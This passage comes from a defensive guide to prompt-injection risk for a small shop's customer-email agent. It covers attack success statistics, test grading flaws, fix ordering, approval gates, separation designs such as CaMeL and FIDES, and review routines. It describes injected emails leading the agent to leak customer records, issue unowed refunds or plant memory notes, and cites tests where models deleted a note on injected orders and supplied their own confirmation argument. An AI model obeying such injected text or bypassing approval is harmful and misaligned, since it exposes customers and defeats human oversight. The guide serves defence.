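Their attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing the shop wouldn't have. They could make many attempts, and against filters they could see the filter's confidence score. A 95% success rate after such a search doesn't mean that 95 out of 100 strangers' emails would work.

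Later work supports the warning about fixed tests but not applying those 2025 rates to current models. When Kurakin and colleagues tried an existing adaptive attack on Gemini 3.6 Flash with its defences on, it broke only 2 of 80 scenarios. Their own attack broke more, as the smaller test showed, so a new model can resist an older adaptive attack and still be vulnerable to a newer one.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks, tested a filter called PIGuard. Fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter and never with it, but adaptive attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time with the filter on. The filter also cut the model's success at ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%, so the shop should test any filter with normal customer emails as well as hostile ones.

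Checks outside the model may resist attacks better, but the evidence is limited. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for attacks on Progent, one such defence. Progent's own developers wrote those attacks, and a more determined attacker might do better.

### What 60 failed attacks can establish

Suppose a tester sends the shop's agent 60 hostile emails and none works. The true success rate could still be well above zero. If each email has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of 60 failures is $(1-p)^{60}$. To find the highest rate that the test doesn't rule out at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5%:

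$$(1-p)^{60}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 4.9\%.$$

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of failed attempts:

| Independent attempts, all failed | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An attacker who sends 100 independent messages, each with a 1% chance of success, has a $1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$ chance of succeeding at least once.

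Both calculations assume independence, which is doubtful. Suppose one email in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one email at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, not the 63% that independence would imply.

The competition is another reason to doubt that test results are independent. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that transferred across 21 of 41 scenarios and several model families. Many attacks can therefore succeed through the same weakness, or fail because they all miss it.

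A tester's 60 emails are also not a random sample of everything an attacker might send. The 4.9% limit applies to messages like the ones tested, and the Comet audit showed how much small differences in spelling can matter. The shop's tester could write 20 substantially different messages and send each one three times, because the tester would learn much less about other messages from 60 runs of one message. The report should then give both how many messages ever worked and how many runs succeeded.

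### When a test measures the wrong thing

A large test can contain few distinct cases. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) re-examined their own experiment on four small models that used tools through an MCP-style interface. Many of its 10,200 recorded runs repeated the same input with settings that removed randomness from the model's output. The runs covered only 180 distinct combinations of model and input, based on 15 underlying tasks. If every attack had failed, treating all 10,200 runs as independent would have put the upper limit on the attack success rate at 0.03%, while counting only 15 independent trials would have put it at 18%.

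Their grading had a more serious fault. Some runs used ordinary tool descriptions and others used hostile ones, and the grader would record an attack success only in the hostile runs. In those, it could count any run that used two tools, even if the user had asked for exactly those actions. The same behaviour could therefore get a different grade depending on the description.

Ahmed and Abbas wrote new grading rules based only on what the agent had done and what it had permission to do. Under these rules, 58 of the 70 requests originally graded as successful attacks or hijack attempts were normal, authorised work. Three actual leaks of protected test data and one unauthorised message remained.

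Another 84 of the 180 requests had produced no result that could be judged under the rules. These included all 45 requests for one model. Counting them as failed attacks would have made that model look perfectly secure, even though the test had provided no evidence about its security.

The experiment's records named different families of attack text, but the software hadn't inserted that text into the models' input. The labels for different defences didn't change the input either. Someone reading only the labels might think the experiment had compared attacks and defences that it never tested.

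Ahmed and Abbas propose a seven-part check. For the shop, the parts become:

1. What did the tester mean to change?
2. Did the exact hostile text reach the agent's input?
3. Was it in the context when the model made its decision?
4. Which tool calls did the harness carry out?
5. Did any of them exceed what the customer was entitled to?
6. Would the same actions get the same grade after an ordinary email?
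7. How many different messages and tasks did the test contain?

For example, a customer who is owed €40 might send an email containing hostile instructions. If the agent refunds the €40 and does nothing else, the attack has failed, however suspicious the email looks. If a spam filter deletes the email, the tester has learned only about the filter. A crash isn't a successful defence either, because the agent may not crash on the next run.

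The grading can still be wrong after passing the sixth check. Two reviewers agreed with each other on all 96 requests they examined, but disagreed with the new rules on four. One disagreement was about whether an unauthorised message had completed the attacker's goal. The owner and tester should agree on what counts as success before the first test.

### Rating a finding

A rating should keep harm, likelihood and evidence separate. Harm is the estimated damage one successful message could do. Likelihood depends on who can attempt the attack and how often it works. Evidence covers how sure the reviewer is that the path exists.

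Padilla also separated severity from confidence in his findings. His software gave a finding 85 to 100 confidence points when it directly confirmed code execution, but fewer than 40 when it had only found suspicious wording. A finding can score high even if the attack rarely works, because the points measure confidence that the path exists.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The base score in version 3.1, which Padilla used, covers how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what access or user action it needs, and how it affects data and services. This method suits ordinary flaws, such as a search tool that lets any visitor run a database command, because the attack works much the same way each time.

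The system is less suitable for the shop's data leak. If we rate the leak as a remote attack of low complexity that needs no login or user action and seriously exposes data, the base score is 7.5. If we rate the complexity as high because the model doesn't always follow the attacker's instructions, the score falls to 5.9. The system has no field for a 3% success rate or for the attacker's ability to try again. Leaks of 50 and 1,950 records could get the same score.

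OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System is meant to cover more of this by adding features of the agent, such as autonomy, tool access and memory, to a CVSS score. These features can help a company compare different agents, but if a reviewer rates them once for the whole agent, they don't help rank two findings on that agent. The shop has only one agent, so it would learn more from the original facts.

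Suppose its tests produced these results:

| Finding | Harm | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email gets customer records sent out | Up to 1,950 records in one run, irreversible | Anyone can try, and 3 of 60 attempts worked | Made-up records reached the tester's mailbox |
| A customer's email gets a refund the shop doesn't owe | Up to €8,000 in one run | Anyone can try, and 0 of 60 attempts worked | The payment system accepted the same refund when the tester requested it directly |
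| The parcel-tracking server accepts requests without a login | Strangers can see delivery statuses | Works every time | The server answered the tester's request |

The data leak should come first. The refund path should come second even though all 60 attempts failed, because only the model's refusal prevented the refund. The tracking server should come last despite having the highest success rate of the three, because the worst confirmed result is that a stranger learns when a parcel will arrive.

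## Choosing fixes and deciding when to review again

Of the three findings from the shop's tests, the open tracking server needs only an ordinary login check, which its supplier has to add. The data leak and the refunds the shop doesn't owe have several possible fixes, and a staff of six can't make them all at once. It makes sense to start with the worst attack path, list the changes outside the model that would block it, and choose the one that interferes least with useful work.

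OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A refund limit therefore belongs in the payment system, and a limit on customer records belongs in the search tool or the database. Controls placed there work whichever source the attacker used, even one the reviewer missed.

### Eight kinds of fix

For the shop, the order might be:

| Fix | What it stops | What remains | Useful work lost |
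|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a source or tool | Every path that needs it | Paths through other tools | Whatever it was doing |
| Bind lookups to the authenticated customer | One customer getting another's record | The customer's own record | Quick help for people who can't log in, such as gift recipients |
| Narrow the credential | Actions the token no longer covers, even if a tool has a bug | Misuse of the remaining rights | None, if the task never needed the right |
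| Add an approval gate | Refunds nobody has looked at | Bad refunds that somebody approves | Instant refunds, and some staff time |
| Restrict destinations | Emails to third parties | Leaks to the person who wrote in | Messages to carriers and suppliers |
| Cap amounts and counts | Very large losses in one run | Small losses, repeated | Unusually large jobs |
| Separate trusted from untrusted text | A stranger's text choosing the next action | False facts in that text | Requests nobody planned for |
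| Filter inputs | Familiar attacks | Attacks reworded to pass | Genuine emails that look suspicious |

Removal comes first because it takes minutes and is easy to check. If nobody reads the agent's posts in the team chat, the shop can delete that tool and stop reviewing the paths through it.

Caps are also quick to add. A limit of 10 calls per run instead of 40 would still be enough for an ordinary email about a late parcel, which takes two, and would reduce the worst case per run to €2,000 in refunds or $9 \times 50 = 450$ records. But an attacker can send four emails instead of one, so the shop also needs a daily limit across all runs. The daily limit creates a small problem, because an attacker who uses it up in the morning leaves no refunds for real customers in the afternoon.

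A list of permitted destinations can be too broad. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security describes attacks that became easier because the allow-list already contained the commands the attacker needed. If the shop allowed emails to every address in its customer table, anyone who had placed an order could still receive leaked data.

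Filters come last because they depend on recognising an attack, and attackers can adapt to them. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that Google adds fixed rules about outgoing links because no detector catches every injection.

### The shop after four fixes

Before any fixes, one run could refund €8,000 or leak 1,950 records. Restricting the email tool to replying to the sender prevents the agent from writing to uninvolved people, but it doesn't reduce the leak, because the attacker is the sender. The agent can still make 39 searches and send all 1,950 records in one reply.

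The second fix limits searches to the sender's own account. One run can then disclose one record, and only if the attacker is a customer. This works only if the shop knows who the sender is. Anyone can forge a From address, and an email can also carry a separate Reply-To address, which many mail programs use for replies. If the harness trusted both, an attacker could pose as one customer after another and collect a record each time. The harness should answer an unverified email with a fixed message asking the customer to log in, and open the account only after they do.

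Binding the searches doesn't reduce the €8,000, since an attacker can put the necessary order details in the email. The third fix holds every refund in a queue until a member of staff approves it, which reduces the unapproved loss to €0. If the agent requests five refunds a day and each takes two minutes to check, staff spend ten minutes a day checking them and customers wait a little longer for their money.

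The queue should show the order, the amount and the delivery status from the carrier's own system. If it shows only the agent's summary, the person approving the refund may be reading the attacker's version of events.

Finally, the harness blocks the agent from saving notes in any run that has read outside email. Every run of the shop's agent starts with an outside email, so the agent stops writing notes and staff write them instead. Staff should also read the existing notes, because one may already be malicious.

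This last fix also matters for the leak. If each search returns only one record but memory is still open, an attacker could plant a note telling the agent to save the details of each customer who writes in, then send a second email asking for the notes. At 30 emails a day, the attacker could collect up to 30 records a day.

| Fixes in place | Unapproved refunds in one run | Records one run can disclose | Carry-over through notes |
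|---|---|---|---|
| None | €8,000 | 1,950 | Yes |
| Replies only to the sender | €8,000 | 1,950 | Yes |
| Also searches only the authenticated sender's account | €8,000 | 1, plus any saved in notes | Yes |
| Also queues refunds | €0 | 1, plus any saved in notes | Yes |
| Also bars memory writes after outside mail | €0 | 1 | No |

The last row assumes that staff have cleared customer details out of the old notes. Some harm is still possible:

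- The agent can post up to 40 false statements in the team chat.
- A hurried person can approve a bad refund of up to €200.
- The agent can give the sender false promises or repeat a wiki page to them.
- Someone who breaks into a customer's account can get that customer's record.

The first two can work together. A post saying that the owner has already agreed to a refund might be enough to get the refund through the queue. The shop could restrict the agent to a fixed message in which it fills in only the order number, such as "Refund waiting for order 3317".

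More elaborate defences leave similar gaps. *APEX* (2026) describes software that writes a contract from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text, then checks each of the agent's actions against that contract. In its tests, no attacks succeeded on five of six benchmarks, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth. But its threat model excludes authorised replies whose content the attacker controls.

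### Who asks before a destructive action

The refund queue works only if something stops the refund. Many teams may assume their software already requires confirmation before deleting data or moving money. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked whether it does.

Either the host or the server can ask a person to approve an MCP tool call. The host, the application that contains the harness, can ask before it forwards the call. The server can send a question through the host, but only if the host supports this. The MCP specification says a person should be able to deny tool calls, but it doesn't say what a server should do when the host can't relay the question. The developers of a mapping server left the server's confirmation off by default because they expected hosts to ask, but many hosts leave confirmation to the server or to whoever builds the application.

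Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 95%. They also examined 41 popular open-source hosts and developer toolkits. In a default setup, 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 toolkits, 32 in total, had no approval step.

Of all possible pairings of the sampled tools with the 25 applications, 60.7% had no enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, judged from their documentation, brought this down to 47.5%. These are shares of possible pairs, so they don't show how many users are exposed. A business may also have turned approval on. AI models did most of the labelling, although human checkers agreed with them on the type of confirmation for 58 of 60 tools.

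In a live test, a user asked an agent to delete one note, and hostile text in the list of notes told it to delete another. Four of five low-cost models deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. Some runs used a deletion tool that required the argument `confirm=true`. When the hostile text didn't mention this argument, the models still supplied it in 127 of 169 attempted deletions. An argument that the model can fill in therefore doesn't work as an approval gate.

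Changing the hosts would help most. If every host asked the user about each tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share among the sampled tools would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would be interrupted more often. For tools that looked destructive but weren't, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

McKerchar warns that people who face 50 approvals a day start clicking through them. He recommends automatic approval for safe, frequent actions and human approval for rare, irreversible ones. The shop's agent would therefore need approval to issue a refund but not to look up an order. The shop's developer should put the approval queue in the payment code and try a refund while no staff are online, to confirm that no money goes out.

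### A planner that never sees the email

With the fixes so far, the model that chooses the tools still reads a stranger's email. Separation designs prevent this. In Willison's Dual LLM pattern, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no access to tools.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, builds on this pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

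1. The planner receives the trusted request and writes a short program in restricted Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model to extract it.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with tags that record restrictions on its use.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy.

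An instruction hidden in an email can influence the extracted fact, but it can't add a tool call to the program. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences on a standard benchmark, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks.

The shop would have trouble using it as it stands, because each run starts with a stranger's email, not a request from someone at the shop. The developer would have to write the plan in advance, perhaps to sort the email into one of six categories, fetch the customer's latest order and fill in the matching reply. That plan could handle late parcels and returns, but a customer who wanted to combine two orders and change the delivery address would have to wait for a person. If someone falsely claimed that a parcel never arrived, the shop could still refund the money even if the quarantined model extracted the claim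 correctly.

Planning also costs money. For agents that operate a desktop computer, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports an average of 73,000 planner tokens and $0.33 per task in one set-up. At that price, planning for 30 emails a day would cost about $10 a day, though answering an email should need much less planning than operating a desktop.

### What a proof says about separation

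CaMeL's designers argued for its security without proving it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives proofs about simplified agents of this kind, and a proof-checking program verified the proofs.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a leak, since a useful agent discloses some data on purpose. Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same controls, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. Take two runs in which the attacker sends the same content and only the secrets differ, $\sigma_1$ in one and $\sigma_2$ in the other. If the attacker observes a difference, the pair $(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ leaks. The agent is relatively secure if

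$$L_{\text{agent}} \subseteq L_{\text{reference}},$$

where each $L$ is the set of leaking pairs and matching runs start with the same stored data and trusted inputs. For example, if an assistant's job is to send a calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar adds no leak. An injection that also obtains a password reset code does.

The main result, the fence theorem, is that an agent is relatively secure whatever its plan if the controls respond to the first untrusted text it reads by permanently withdrawing every tool an injection could call. The controls silently refuse each injected call, so the attacker sees the same messages as they would from the reference agent. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that when the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on the secrets or on earlier refusals. It covers the content and order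 of messages, but not their timing.

The first thing the shop's agent reads is a stranger's email, so a fence would remove its email and refund tools before it could help anyone. Dongol points out that controls that refuse every call are trivially secure by this definition, so a team has to test separately whether the agent still does its job.

The results for separation designs are mixed:

- Without tags, a dual-model agent can leak, because the quarantined model can copy private notes into an answer that the plan then sends.
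- With tags, a small example was secure however the quarantined model behaved. But the controls refused the honest reply too.
- Tags can miss a leak when the plan sends "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer. Neither number is private, but the choice between them can reveal something private.

CaMeL has a strict mode meant to close the last gap, which Dongol hasn't modelled.

The definition can also allow a leak that most people would reject. For example, an agent might tell callers whether a guessed postcode is correct. For any two postcodes, some guess distinguishes them, so under the basic definition an injection that reveals the whole postcode leaks nothing new. Dongol gives a stricter version that flags this leak.

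The proofs don't cover refunds, because they deal with leaks and exclude attacks that only make the agent do something harmful. They also exclude agents whose model chooses every call, as the shop's does. The shop can still borrow some of Dongol's design rules. The most useful is to approve an exact call instead of a tool. If staff approve "one refund", an injected refund may use up the approval before the intended one does, whereas an approval for €40 on order 3317 can't be used for any other refund.

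### Have production tools adopted these designs?

McKerchar reported that no mainstream harness, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. Shortly afterwards, on 20 May 2026, Microsoft released a related defence called FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES. It gives each piece of content one label for whether it is trusted and another for whether it is private (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). The labels carry over through tool calls, so software can refuse an action because of where its inputs came from. Developers can use FIDES today, but they have to choose the policies, and a strict policy could block the shop's replies for the same reason as the fence. Microsoft's *information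 flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes coding-assistant prototypes based on GitHub Copilot CLI.

Google describes a different design for Gemini, in which the planner, the model that chooses the tools, still reads untrusted text. Classifiers scan emails and web pages before the planner receives them, fixed rules limit outgoing links, and another agent is meant to require confirmation before high-impact actions. A shop that rents its agent should therefore not assume that the planner is kept separate from untrusted text, and can ask the provider whether it ever reads customers' emails.

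### The Sophos, SANS and AWS guidance

Most teams will have to rely on simpler controls for now. McKerchar's article for Sophos sets out seven measures for the next one to six months. In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance with three AWS specialists. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises it. Both sets of advice are mainly for larger companies, so the last column of this table describes what each measure would do for the shop if its other fixes were not yet in place.

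| Sophos measure | Closest SANS and AWS advice | Effect on the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent in a sandbox | None in the summary | None on the totals, since its own tools do the harm |
| Keep credentials out of the agent's reach | Use the company's existing access rules | None on the totals, since the agent needs no password to misuse a tool |
| Give tools a fixed format, behind a separate program | Refuse every tool call that no rule allows | Depends on whether the format still lets the model choose the customer |
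| Restrict and monitor outgoing traffic | Redact personal data on the way out | Could catch a bulk leak, if the check covers email |
| Put endpoint security on the agent's machine | Collect 30 days of normal behaviour, then set alerts | Little, since refunds and emails look normal |
| Require human approval for irreversible actions | Send high-impact actions to a person | Unapproved refunds fall to €0 |
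| Check what passes into memory and between agents | None in the summary | Logging reveals a planted note but doesn't block it |

The two agree on the main point, that the controls have to sit outside the model. Both also recommend human approval for serious actions, detailed logs and a rule check on each tool call, and both mention Cedar, a language for writing such rules. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) makes similar recommendations for companies that deploy agents. None of the three reports a measured reduction in harm, so their agreement shows what practitioners currently recommend but not how well it works.

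The most helpful advice for the shop is in the SANS and AWS guidance, which recommends limiting each query to what the user may see, before any results reach the model. This change reduces 1,950 records to one. McKerchar mentions least privilege but proposes no equivalent measure, though he pays more attention to memory and to changes in the agent's own tools and permissions.

Rittenhouse and Johnson write that "the model is never the control". Another AWS post calls for fixed controls outside the agent, but suggests that specialised AI agents might eventually replace some of them. A small team should stay with fixed rules because it can test those itself.

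### What makes a review out of date

A review describes the agent as it was on the day of the tests. OpenAI recommends reviewing an agent again when it gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new place to run. It also warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. The team should keep the new action switched off until somebody has reviewed it.

| Change | What is out of date | What to redo |
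|---|---|---|
| New source | The inventory and the source and sink matrix | Find out who can write to it, and trace where the text could lead |
| New tool, or a new action in an old one | The harm estimate | Recalculate the worst case, including combinations with other tools |
| Wider permission or higher limit | The list of rights and the harm estimate | Send forbidden requests directly, without the model |
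| New model or model version | The attack success rates | Send the saved test messages again |
| Changed tool description | The record of what the agent reads | Compare it with the saved copy before the agent loads it |

A new model doesn't change the shop's limits of €0 and one record, because ordinary code enforces them, but it may change how often the agent posts nonsense in the team chat. The provider of a rented agent can change the model on its own, so the shop should ask for notice or choose a fixed version if the provider offers one.

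### A routine for small teams

The shop should keep one folder with the inventory, the current settings, a copy of every tool description, the harm estimate and the test messages from the last review. At each change, someone can then do the following in a morning:

1. Write down what is changing and why, and save the old settings.
2. Update the inventory and note who can write to any new source.
3. Recalculate the most the agent could spend, disclose or change in one run.
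4. On the staging copy, request another customer's record, an unapproved refund and a memory write directly from the tools. The software should refuse the record and the write, and hold the refund in the queue.
5. Send the saved hostile messages, for example 20 messages three times each, along with ten ordinary emails to check that the agent still does its job.
6. Stop the agent and cancel its token. These are separate jobs, since a cancelled token doesn't stop work already under way and a stopped agent may leave a valid token behind.
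7. Have a second person read the results and approve the change.

If step 4 fails, the shop delays the change, even if the model refused every hostile message in step 5. The shop can skip all of these steps when it is only fixing a typo in a wiki page.

The agent should not be able to install tools or change its settings. The shop should also schedule a regular check, perhaps once a quarter, to compare the saved copies with what is running, because a supplier may release an update without announcing it.

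### When outside help is worth paying for

The shop can do its own sums and resend its own messages. It should pay somebody when a mistake would cost more than it can bear and nobody on the team can test the control that prevents it. Good reasons include:

- The agent is about to get a shell, or a tool that pays anyone other than the original customer.
- The shop is changing how it verifies customers or issues tokens.
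- The agent will start handling unusually sensitive data, such as medical details.
- A direct request in step 4 went through and the developer can't explain why.
- Someone has found signs of a real attack.

The best time for the shop to pay a tester is just after it makes the four fixes. Its estimate then depends on two pieces of code, the login check and the refund queue, and the person who wrote them is poorly placed to find their faults. The tester could spend the whole budget trying to open a second customer's record and to get a refund past the queue, mostly without involving the model.
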